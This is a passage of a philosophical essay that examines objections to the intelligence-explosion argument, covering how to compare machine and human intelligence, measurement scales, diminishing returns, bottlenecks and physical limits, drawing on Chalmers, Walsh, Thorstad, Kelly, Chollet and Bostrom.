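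Chalmers answers Walsh's question if it is a request for a definition. He defines AI as matching the average human in intelligence and AI+ as exceeding the most intelligent human. He allows for a blurred border between systems that count as AI+ and systems that don't, since his induction can start from any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator.

Walsh also asks a harder question: why should either level be a tipping point? Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around us, Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. He accepts that there may be a tipping point, but sees no reason for it to be at our level.

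The best reply is that the human level matters only because people currently do the research that improves AI, so the pace could change once machines do that research better than people do. But this reply changes the threshold. The average person designs no AI systems, so surpassing the average person would not change the pace. A machine would have to outdo the people who build AI, working with their tools and colleagues.

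François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks tools and colleagues make up most of what we call human intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet holds that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilization, and that at present our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. His evidence includes feral children, who grow up without human culture and never fully acquire language. If he is right, a machine that outperforms a lone human brain has surpassed only a small part of human intelligence.

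MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) addresses this point using the game of Go. Human masters learn from stronger players and a vast record of past games, and even the most talented person reinventing Go alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from recorded human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself. Stored culture is therefore not always out of a machine's reach, since a machine can sometimes absorb it or rebuild it. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can play it millions of times a day, while much of what people know came from slow experiments on the physical world. The example leaves open how much of civilization's knowledge a machine could rebuild so quickly.

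The choice of comparison makes a large difference to Good's argument:

| The machine outdoes | What follows for Good's loop |
|---|---|
| an average person working alone | very little, since such a person designs no AI |
| the most capable person working alone | it is AI+ in Chalmers's sense, but a company may still design better machines |
| the most capable person with the usual tools | it could replace any single engineer |
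| a whole AI laboratory | it can design better machines than its makers can |
| all of humanity together | human help no longer adds much |

Bostrom separates two of these levels. In his 2014 book, he describes a system that first reaches rough parity with a human baseline, and only later with the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Chalmers sets the baseline at "current human standards" and stipulates that people with brain implants or technologically extended minds count as artificial, and as AI+ if they are intelligent enough.

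Chalmers is one of the philosophers who proposed that a tool can be part of its user's mind. If so, the stipulation implies that a very good engineer with a laptop might already be AI+, because the two together can do things that no unaided person can. Teams of such engineers have been designing better laptops for decades, and the result has been ordinary technological progress. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Prinz (2013) objects more broadly that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little, since the same inductive reasoning would imply that the singularity already exists.

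Chalmers has a partial answer for the engineers. He expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to run into limits of speed and brain architecture, so it would be at best the first stage of an explosion. This seems right, but it means that AI+ as he defines it is not enough for the next step, because the system also has to be free of those limits. On the whole, asking "which human?" divides the singularity into several events, which could happen years apart, but does not make it meaningless. A forecaster who gives a single date has to say which event it is for.

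### One ladder or many abilities

Even after choosing which humans to compare a machine with, we still have to specify what the machine is better at. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, a genius higher up and AI about to climb past both. He compares this picture to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species is the product of about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Biologists can draw the tree of life as a disc that branches outwards, with all living species on the rim.

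Kelly thinks minds are like this too. He points out that nobody has a measure for ranking animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but most of its other abilities are weak compared with ours. Calculators and search engines are also better than us at only a few things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who write about technology and business, likewise denied in August 2026 that people and machines can be placed on a single scale.

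The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to list them or to decide how much each should count. Any single score for intelligence therefore depends on how someone sorts tasks into types and weights each type. If one scoring method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible method will give it a very different score.

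In a hypothetical example, a human scores 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 on three tasks, and a machine scores 99, 80 and 10.

| How the three scores combine | Human | Machine | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 60 | 63 | machine |
| weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | 57.5 | 49.75 | human |
| equal weights, but multiplying the scores and taking the cube root | 59.4 | 42.9 | human |
| only the best score counts | 70 | 99 | machine |
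| only the worst score counts | 50 | 10 | human |

The human and the machine stay the same from row to row. They tie when the third task carries about 38 percent of the total weight and the first two split the rest equally. Equal weights give the third task 33 percent, so a fairly small disagreement about its importance changes which of them scores higher. The cube root in the third row penalizes a very bad score more heavily than an ordinary average does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that one might want such a rule so that great success at one kind of task can't make up for incompetence at others.

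The choice of weights stops mattering only when one system is better at every task. If the machine raised its third score from 10 to 51, it would be ahead on all three tasks, and no set of weights could put the human in front. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses this point against Kelly. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, so each is the better player even though the skill has many dimensions. Kelly's inference from "many dimensions" to "meaningless" is therefore invalid.

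His weaker claim still holds. Whether a machine is ahead on every task depends on which tasks are on the list, and a critic can always add one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI, even over machines that are extremely good at most of what professors value. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such cases by requiring superiority only in "virtually all" domains, which permits a few exceptions, and only in domains "of interest", which excludes tasks nobody cares about. Both qualifications are reasonable, but somebody has to decide how many exceptions to allow and which tasks are interesting, which is a milder version of choosing the weights.

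Kelly also argues that no machine will do everything better than us because engineering always involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and a general-purpose mind would likewise lose to specialized ones. This argument gives good reason to expect specialized machines to beat a general one, but little reason to expect people to beat it, since people are also products of trade-offs and have much less memory and energy to work with. According to the CITP post, superintelligence need not be unlimited and "only needs to outperform us".

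### Whether general intelligence exists

A single scale would be less arbitrary if one underlying ability explained performance across very different tasks. Many psychologists think people have something like this ability. They call it *g*, for general intelligence, and use it to explain why scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Others regard *g* as a statistical artifact. Chalmers notes that even if *g* is real in humans, the correlations behind it need not hold in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of language models, which can score above the human average on IQ tests. Nobody should infer from this that the models have the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in a person, so *g* cannot serve as a common scale for people and machines.

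Some researchers go further and deny that people are general at all. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his argument that we seem general to ourselves because we can consider only the problems we can imagine, and there are many we cannot. His favourite example is chess, which he said people are terrible at because we lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

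The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides of the dispute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. He used "general" to mean that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks this is roughly true of brains and of large AI models. He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

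Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors took up the dispute in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult.

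Both sides seem right about what they are measuring. LeCun measures human abilities against all possible problems, nearly all of which no one will ever want to solve, while Hassabis measures what a brain could learn without practical limits. Neither measure settles whether machines can surpass people. The chess example counts against calling that question meaningless, because it works only if "plays chess better than any human" has a clear meaning. Goldfeder and colleagues don't think the question is meaningless either, and want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. So one can reject the idea of general intelligence completely and still expect machines to surpass us.

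Chollet's 2017 essay supported the same denial with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, after two heads, a sequence of three coin flips can only be heads-heads-heads or heads-heads-tails. If all sequences are equally likely, any prediction of the third flip is right half the time. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row. In a world where every sequence is equally likely, noticing patterns is useless, and no predictor is more intelligent than any other.

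MIRI answers that we do not live in such a world. Ours has regularities, and some predictors cope with a wider range of them than others:

1. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It does very well with a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time and badly with most others.
2. Laplace's rule of succession starts without an opinion and learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a few hundred flips it is about as good as the first rule on that rule's own coin, and it also handles a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time.
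3. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads-tails-tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads and never notice the order.
4. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. No real computer could run it, but it would learn patterns that people miss.

Each of these is more general than the one before in any world much like ours. The list is also a good answer to Chollet's remark that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. People have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the reasoning that works on Earth works there too.

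Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out that people fail in most places, including the deep sea, the Earth's crust and the centre of a star. But they concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". So the no-free-lunch argument fails, and some minds are more general than others. But MIRI's list doesn't provide a ranking of two minds that each see patterns the other misses, as in the example with three tasks.

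### How far ahead?

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and their weights, and the machine scored higher than humans, the scores would not establish how far ahead it was. When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it goes from 50 to 68. It is warmer on both scales, but the doubling in Celsius doesn't mean it is twice as warm, because the zero on each scale is a convention.

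Walsh makes a stronger version of this point using logarithmic scales. If four generations of machines have intelligences of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, growth is exponential. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and growth is linear. Chalmers concedes that some rescaled measure will almost certainly break his argument. Restricting the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements does not help much, because people are much better at ranking intelligence than at judging the size of the differences. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than the average physicist, but hardly anyone has an opinion on whether he was 10 percent more intelligent or ten times as intelligent.

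Chalmers defines AI++ as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but "as far" can be read in two ways. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human 100. An AI++ then needs at least 199, about twice the human's score, if "as far" means the same difference, and at least 10,000, a hundred times the human's score, if it means the same ratio. Chalmers elsewhere suggests a hundredfold multiple, so he may have the ratio in mind. But ratios are only meaningful if a score of zero means no intelligence at all, and nobody has said what that would be for this purpose.

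Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence were instead measured in doublings from a single transistor, it would only have tripled, from about 12 to about 37.

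Thorstad asks anyone who accepts the larger figure to explain which notion of intelligence makes it true, and why a gain on that scale should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. He does not say that the figure is false. His demand is a fair one to make of people who infer intelligence from hardware trends, but it is less of a problem for Chalmers, who gave such trends little weight.

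Critics also have to be careful about scales. Thorstad reports a survey of computer performance in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and he takes this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, one rated 800 above about a hundred times as much, and one rated 1,200 above about a thousand times as much. If a program gains 400 rating points every few years, its rating rises linearly while the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's rises exponentially. Kurzweil described a similar combination of linear and exponential growth when Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He wrote back that capability rises one level at a time, and that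 each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity.

The scale objection does not affect the claim that a machine has surpassed a person, because rescaling never changes who is ahead. It does affect terms that describe distance and pace, such as "far above", "proportionate", "exponential" and "explosion". Proponents cannot treat the objection as a technicality, because those terms distinguish a singularity from a machine that is somewhat better than us.

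### What Chalmers defined and what he did not

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York (CUNY) and wrote a scathing account of the talk, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. He complained that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++, which he considered a serious fault in a philosophy talk. Even if that was true of the talk, it is not true of the printed paper, where Chalmers defines all three terms before he states the argument. Chalmers also thanks audiences at several talks there, including one at CUNY.

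Pigliucci had a better objection, that one would have to measure intelligence quantitatively to tell AI from AI+ or AI++. He is right about telling AI+ from AI++, which requires knowing how far apart two levels of intelligence are. But telling AI from AI+ requires only knowing which level is higher, since AI+ is any AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

When members of the audience pressed this point, Chalmers said that his argument depended not on intelligence but on a quantity G, which Pigliucci found hopelessly unspecified. Chalmers's paper defines G as any ability such that having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is an ability that we care about and that increases when G increases enough. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and a particular kind of reasoning for H. He argues that if people can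 build a machine with more G than they have, G will explode, and H with it, unless something prevents this.

This version has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether programming, vision and wisdom belong on one scale, and it leaves open which abilities would explode. Chalmers finds an explosion more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He also relaxes the link between G and H. For instance, better programmers need not be happier themselves, as long as they are better at creating happy systems.

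However, the definition of G still contains the word "proportionate". Like intelligence, programming ability has no natural unit, and a logarithmic scale can turn its explosion into a straight line too. Replacing intelligence with G therefore specifies what machines would surpass humans at, but not by how much. The remaining problem is more manageable because one can tie programming to quantities that have units, such as the hours a task would take a skilled person, though it remains an open question whether anyone can build a fair test on that basis.

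### A vague word can have clear cases

The obvious reply to all these critics is that most useful words are vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men are clearly bald. In the same way, "more intelligent than a human" might have no sharp border and still clearly apply to some future machine.

The reply works well against Walsh's question about the average and the smartest person, because if a machine is far above both, the choice between them doesn't matter. It also removes the need for exact definitions of AI and AI+. It works against the ladder objection whenever the machine is ahead on every task people care about, as the centre fielders are.

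This reply does not work for a machine with great strengths and great weaknesses, because such a machine is not a borderline case, meaning a near tie that a small change would settle. In the invented example, even if the machine scored a perfect 100 on the first two tasks, it would still be behind by 55 to 57.5 on the second set of weights, but ahead by 70 to 60 on equal weights. People who disagree about the weights would therefore still disagree about whether the machine is ahead. The reply also doesn't help with how far ahead a machine is, because showing that it is clearly ahead doesn't show that it is a hundred times ahead.

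Proponents can also weight abilities by their consequences. In an example from MIRI, someone in 1517 could study the design for an air conditioner without seeing that it would cool a house, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. A civilization that can produce such a design is in an important sense ahead of one that can't understand it, even if there is no unit of intelligence. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, but people decide whether the forest is cut down. If the worry is about who controls the future, abilities such as science, engineering and persuasion deserve a lot of weight, and remembering acorns deserves almost none. Someone with a different worry, such as whether machines will be wiser than we are, would need different weights.

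## The case that self-improvement would slow down

Walsh and Thorstad deny that machines would improve themselves at a runaway pace, a position compatible with accepting that intelligence is measurable and even that machines will soon have more of it than people. Walsh expects superhuman machines but thinks people may have to program much of the machines' ability "painfully" by hand. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve afterwards. Both reject the proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

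Progress could slow down in two ways. It might approach a ceiling, which could be just above human level or vastly higher, or it might continue forever without speeding up. Sceptics sometimes switch between these two claims, but evidence for a ceiling is little help in predicting how fast progress would be below it.

### A faster dog

Proponents often point out that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. Walsh replies, adapting an idea of Vinge's, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

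Yampolskiy (2017), also a computer scientist, answered Walsh's arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He points out that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognize live speech, but a much faster one can do it. He also argues that a dog might play decent chess after thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network rather like ours, but nobody can run that experiment. The processor example works only because somebody has already written the speech program. More speed can make a slow method usable, but it cannot supply a missing one. Yampolskiy's own earlier work also counts against him. In 2015 he argued that a system that buys more memory has not recursively improved itself, because it is no better at making improvements. To do that, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

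The example of a fast-thinking dog is a good argument against inferring intelligence from clock speed. It is a much weaker argument against Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which the designers have human ability from the start. They can already design chips, which a dog cannot do at any speed, so running them faster will get them through the available ideas sooner. Further progress then depends on how many good ideas are left.

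### How shrinking gains add up

Walsh thinks most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns, with early gains coming easily and later ones with great difficulty. He suggests this helps explain why early AI researchers were so optimistic. A system could improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a fixed ceiling. In his example, each improvement is half the size of the last and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This holds if the first improvement adds half the starting level, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

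Chalmers considers a series in which intelligence grows by 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on. It is 10 percent above the starting level after one generation, then 15.5, 18.4 and 19.9 percent, and never gets beyond 21.4 percent. Even if the first generation doubles the original intelligence and the gains then halve in the same way, the total stays below five times the original level.

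Yampolskiy objects that diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has ever smaller terms, but its sum grows without limit. He is right, and this shows that Walsh's conclusion depends on how quickly the gains shrink. But a sum can grow without limit and still grow extremely slowly:

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase |
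|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 13,781 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.10 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (half the last gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

The middle row has no ceiling, but hardly anyone would call it an explosion. It could become one only if the generations also became extremely short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study published by Forethought, makes the general point that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

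A runaway therefore requires that gains not shrink too fast. Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind. The arithmetic can't establish how fast gains shrink, so evidence that diminishing returns apply to AI has to come from the history of research.

### Whether good ideas get harder to find

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called one version of this objection the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought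 a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, because it would require a massive acceleration of science. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to take a very long time.

Developers built today's language models without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, so building AI from scratch depended much less on neuroscience than Allen and Greaves assumed. Their complexity brake may still apply to research in general. Walsh applies it this way, arguing that even exponentially improving AI systems might gain little if the problems they have to solve get harder even faster. He notes that some people think this is happening in theoretical physics.

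Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, because those fish swim near the surface and are easily fooled. Later ones take hours, then days. He takes his figures from three fields:

- The US drug regulator approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
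- Developed countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into it.

Thorstad doesn't think machines would escape this by being better researchers, because easy discoveries are running out no matter who does the research. He allows one partial exception, because machines are very good at mastering the growing stock of existing knowledge, which human researchers find hard.

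The best reply is a comment on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper. The commenter points out that progress can accelerate even when each doubling is harder than the last, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty. This is mathematically correct, and the semiconductor figures illustrate it. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubles 21 to 22 times in 43 years. An eighteenfold rise in effort over that period means that each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If machines did all the research, and doubling chip capacity doubled the amount of research they could do, effort would rise by 100 percent at each step while difficulty rose by only 14 percent. Each doubling would then take about 57 percent as long as the last, so progress would keep accelerating.

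Thorstad's evidence of falling productivity is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because it comes from a period when the number of human researchers grew slowly compared with the number of transistors. The calculation also favors proponents far too much in one respect, because it assumes that research needs only more chips.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He expects such bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, and if these already perform nearly as well as they can, little room for improvement remains. Better hardware depends on mines, factories, machine tools and power stations, and nobody can make all of them thousands of times more efficient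 overnight.

He writes in one place that a bottleneck would slow growth, and in another that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. His argument supports the first claim better than the second, because a limit on the speed of research doesn't limit how far research can go. A laboratory working ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into each year. That would be very dramatic, though it isn't the explosion Good described.

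*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a more specific bottleneck, the need to judge the results. A system that generates its own training material can produce many candidate improvements, but it still needs a way to tell which are better and which are merely different. Self-play in a game avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won, whatever the players believe. In broad self-improvement, the evaluator itself may have to get better. The more of the process happens inside the system, the greater the danger that it will optimize a poor substitute for the real goal, or treat agreement with itself as proof that it is right.

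This objection seems more useful than a general warning about slow components because it predicts where self-improvement should work and where it should stall. AI systems ought to improve quickly at tasks with an independent test, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at choosing which research is worth doing. An intelligence explosion could still happen if enough of AI research turned out to be work with such a test.

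### Limits of physics and of computation

Walsh points out that any thinking machine must obey the laws of physics. It can't send signals faster than light or know a particle's exact position and momentum together. Complex systems may also have limits that nobody could derive from basic physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on the correlation between brain size and social group size among primates. Intelligence might have a similar limit. He sees no reason to think that humans are close to it, or to assume that it is far above us.

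Thorstad also points to limits that engineers already face. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more power, and circuits overheat. New chip plants cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so quantum effects make them harder to shrink further. He infers that growth will slow while people look for ways around such limits, and perhaps afterwards too.

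Proponents have the stronger argument about how far away the limits are. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on that much power, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws fifty million times as much. If transistors stopped shrinking, there would still be other ways to add computing power. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects the energy we can foresee to last for many generations of AI+, which may find more. Yampolskiy likewise thinks the limits may be too remote to affect what we would observe. He adds that some physical constants might change faster than machines improve, but this is too speculative to support the argument.

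Other limits come from mathematics. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance of them, however fast the hardware. For others, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponential progress in computing helps little. Suppose a program finds the shortest route through several cities by checking every possible order. If a computer can just manage 20 cities, one that is a million times faster can manage only 24. Walsh admits that much of this theory concerns the worst case, and that AI researchers often use heuristics, shortcuts that usually give a good answer without a guarantee. But he argues that there are also limits to how good heuristics can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems.

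Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That seems enough to answer the general argument, because people cannot solve undecidable problems either and have still transformed the planet. The argument matters for an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI is a problem on which extra ability achieves very little.

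Another post in the Princeton CITP series treats this as an open question in computational complexity, the study of how much more can be achieved with more computing resources. Its author, who has worked in that field, finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, where each gain requires more computing than the last. In the post's simple model, the rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 10, and intelligence would grow only slightly faster than at a constant rate. The author does not claim to know that machine design works like this, but the possibility means that Good was not justified in calling the explosion unquestionable.

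### More computing, smaller gains

Thorstad has some evidence that performance grows more slowly than computing power. He relies on a survey that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, researchers used exponentially more computing power over the years and got roughly linear gains. The objection that chess ratings are logarithmic does not refute the other examples, though a critic can question whether each of them is measured on the right scale.

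Thorstad also cites scaling laws, the statistical relations between a language model's errors and its size, training data and training computing power. The errors follow a power law, so each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. By the leading estimates, the gains fall short of the proportional ones that the proportionality thesis needs. Anyone who thinks these measures miss the point could propose others that rise exponentially, but he says nobody has proposed a plausible one.

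A similar dispute took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in response to a post called *rebooting the singularity*. The post discusses a paper that one of its two authors wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought. A commenter argued that doubling the time ChatGPT spends thinking does not make its answers twice as good, so doubling the computing power would not amount to doubling the number of researchers. That author replied that a laboratory would use the extra power to run more copies of its AI researcher on different tasks, rather than spend it all on one task. If a company could duplicate one of its most talented engineers, the copies might be worth more than the same number of new employees, because the company has already hired the best people and later recruits will be worse on average.

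The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would help, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. The commenter believed science needs people who disagree. Both points seem right. Copies can specialize and retrain, so they are worth more than the same engineer thinking for longer, but a thousand of them are probably worth less than a thousand times as much as one.

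Thorstad argues against the claim that single artificial agents would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A commenter on *Summary* suggests that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have much the same practical effect, however intelligent each worker was. Thorstad's evidence about performance counts much less strongly against a vast increase in competent labour than against a single vastly superhuman agent.

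### The infinite population of November 2026

Some proponents rely more on the shape of past growth than on mechanisms. In the 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning, by Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors, the population reached infinity in November 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The model was not foolish. The simplest curve of this type makes population inversely proportional to the time remaining before the final date, so halving the time left doubles the population. If one sets such a curve to match the world's 1.6 billion people in 1900, it does very well for the next 75 years:

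| Year | Hyperbolic curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 29.5 | 7.8 |

The population curve was still almost exactly right in 1975, fifteen years after the forecast, but by 2020 it was wrong by a factor of nearly four. Birth rates had fallen as countries grew richer, which weakened the feedback between population size and growth long before the planet ran out of room. The past values of a hyperbolic trend contain no information about when the mechanism behind it will change.

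The failure shows that a good fit over many decades is weak evidence that a curve will hold at its steepest part, which is the only part that matters for a singularity. Machine intelligence may not follow the same course, because population growth depended on the choices of billions of parents and AI systems do not reproduce in that way.

A reader of *Summary* asked why growth would have to be "sustained", since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The response there was that acceleration that soon ends would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. If that definition is right, surpassing human intelligence by a fairly modest amount could be enough, and an argument that growth must eventually level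 off would not rule out a singularity.

### Turing, Moore's law and the burden of proof

The population forecast also bears on the first of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before one looks at the evidence. He argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual that showing physics permits it, or listing a few suggestive considerations, isn't enough.

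A commenter on *Summary* disputes the starting point. Some economic historians find that growth over the very long run has been hyperbolic, and if they are right, expecting the pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. But population growth was part of that pattern and no longer follows it. Long-run economic growth is also several steps removed from machine intelligence, as the commenter partly acknowledges. Thorstad seems right that proponents have to produce positive evidence, though how much they need depends on a starting probability about which reasonable people differ.

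He then argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not supply it. Chalmers relies on a comparison between Turing and an average person, but this takes its example from the period that most favours Chalmers's case, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers.

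Chalmers could compare design skill throughout, but Thorstad thinks the example would then fail for two reasons. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and if Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, the difference in their design skill looks large. Chalmers can answer that the difference is small on a scale running from mice to superintelligences. But the first computers were arguably below the mouse on that scale, so the example does not show that a small gain in the designer's skill produces a larger gain in the next generation.

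Bostrom's defence relies on Moore's law. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. If so, the effort needed for each unit of improvement has fallen in inverse proportion to the system's capacity, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the system supplies the effort itself. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since semiconductor research took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that intelligence did not double every time hardware did.

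The first correction weakens the case for a runaway less than he suggests. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The effort needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. Measured in transistors, Bostrom's recalcitrance fell, and correcting the effort alone would still leave him with a runaway.

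The second correction is therefore the one that matters. If intelligence rises by one unit with each doubling of hardware, then the last unit took eighteen times as much effort as the first, and recalcitrance rose. Moore's law doesn't show whether to count intelligence this way or in proportion to transistors. Bostrom would need an independent reason to think that intelligence grows in step with transistors, and the evidence from weather forecasts and scaling laws suggests that it doesn't.

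### What the objections leave standing

Only the limits of physics and mathematics rule anything out completely, and they rule out infinite speed or intelligence, which most careful proponents had already stopped claiming. Gains that halve with every generation would also prevent a runaway, but whether AI research behaves this way is an empirical question. Bottlenecks would limit the speed of self-improvement, but nobody can calculate that limit without knowing which work resists automation. The faster-dog argument, the demand for extraordinary evidence and the criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom instead remove reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion, and leave the burden of proof with those who expect one.

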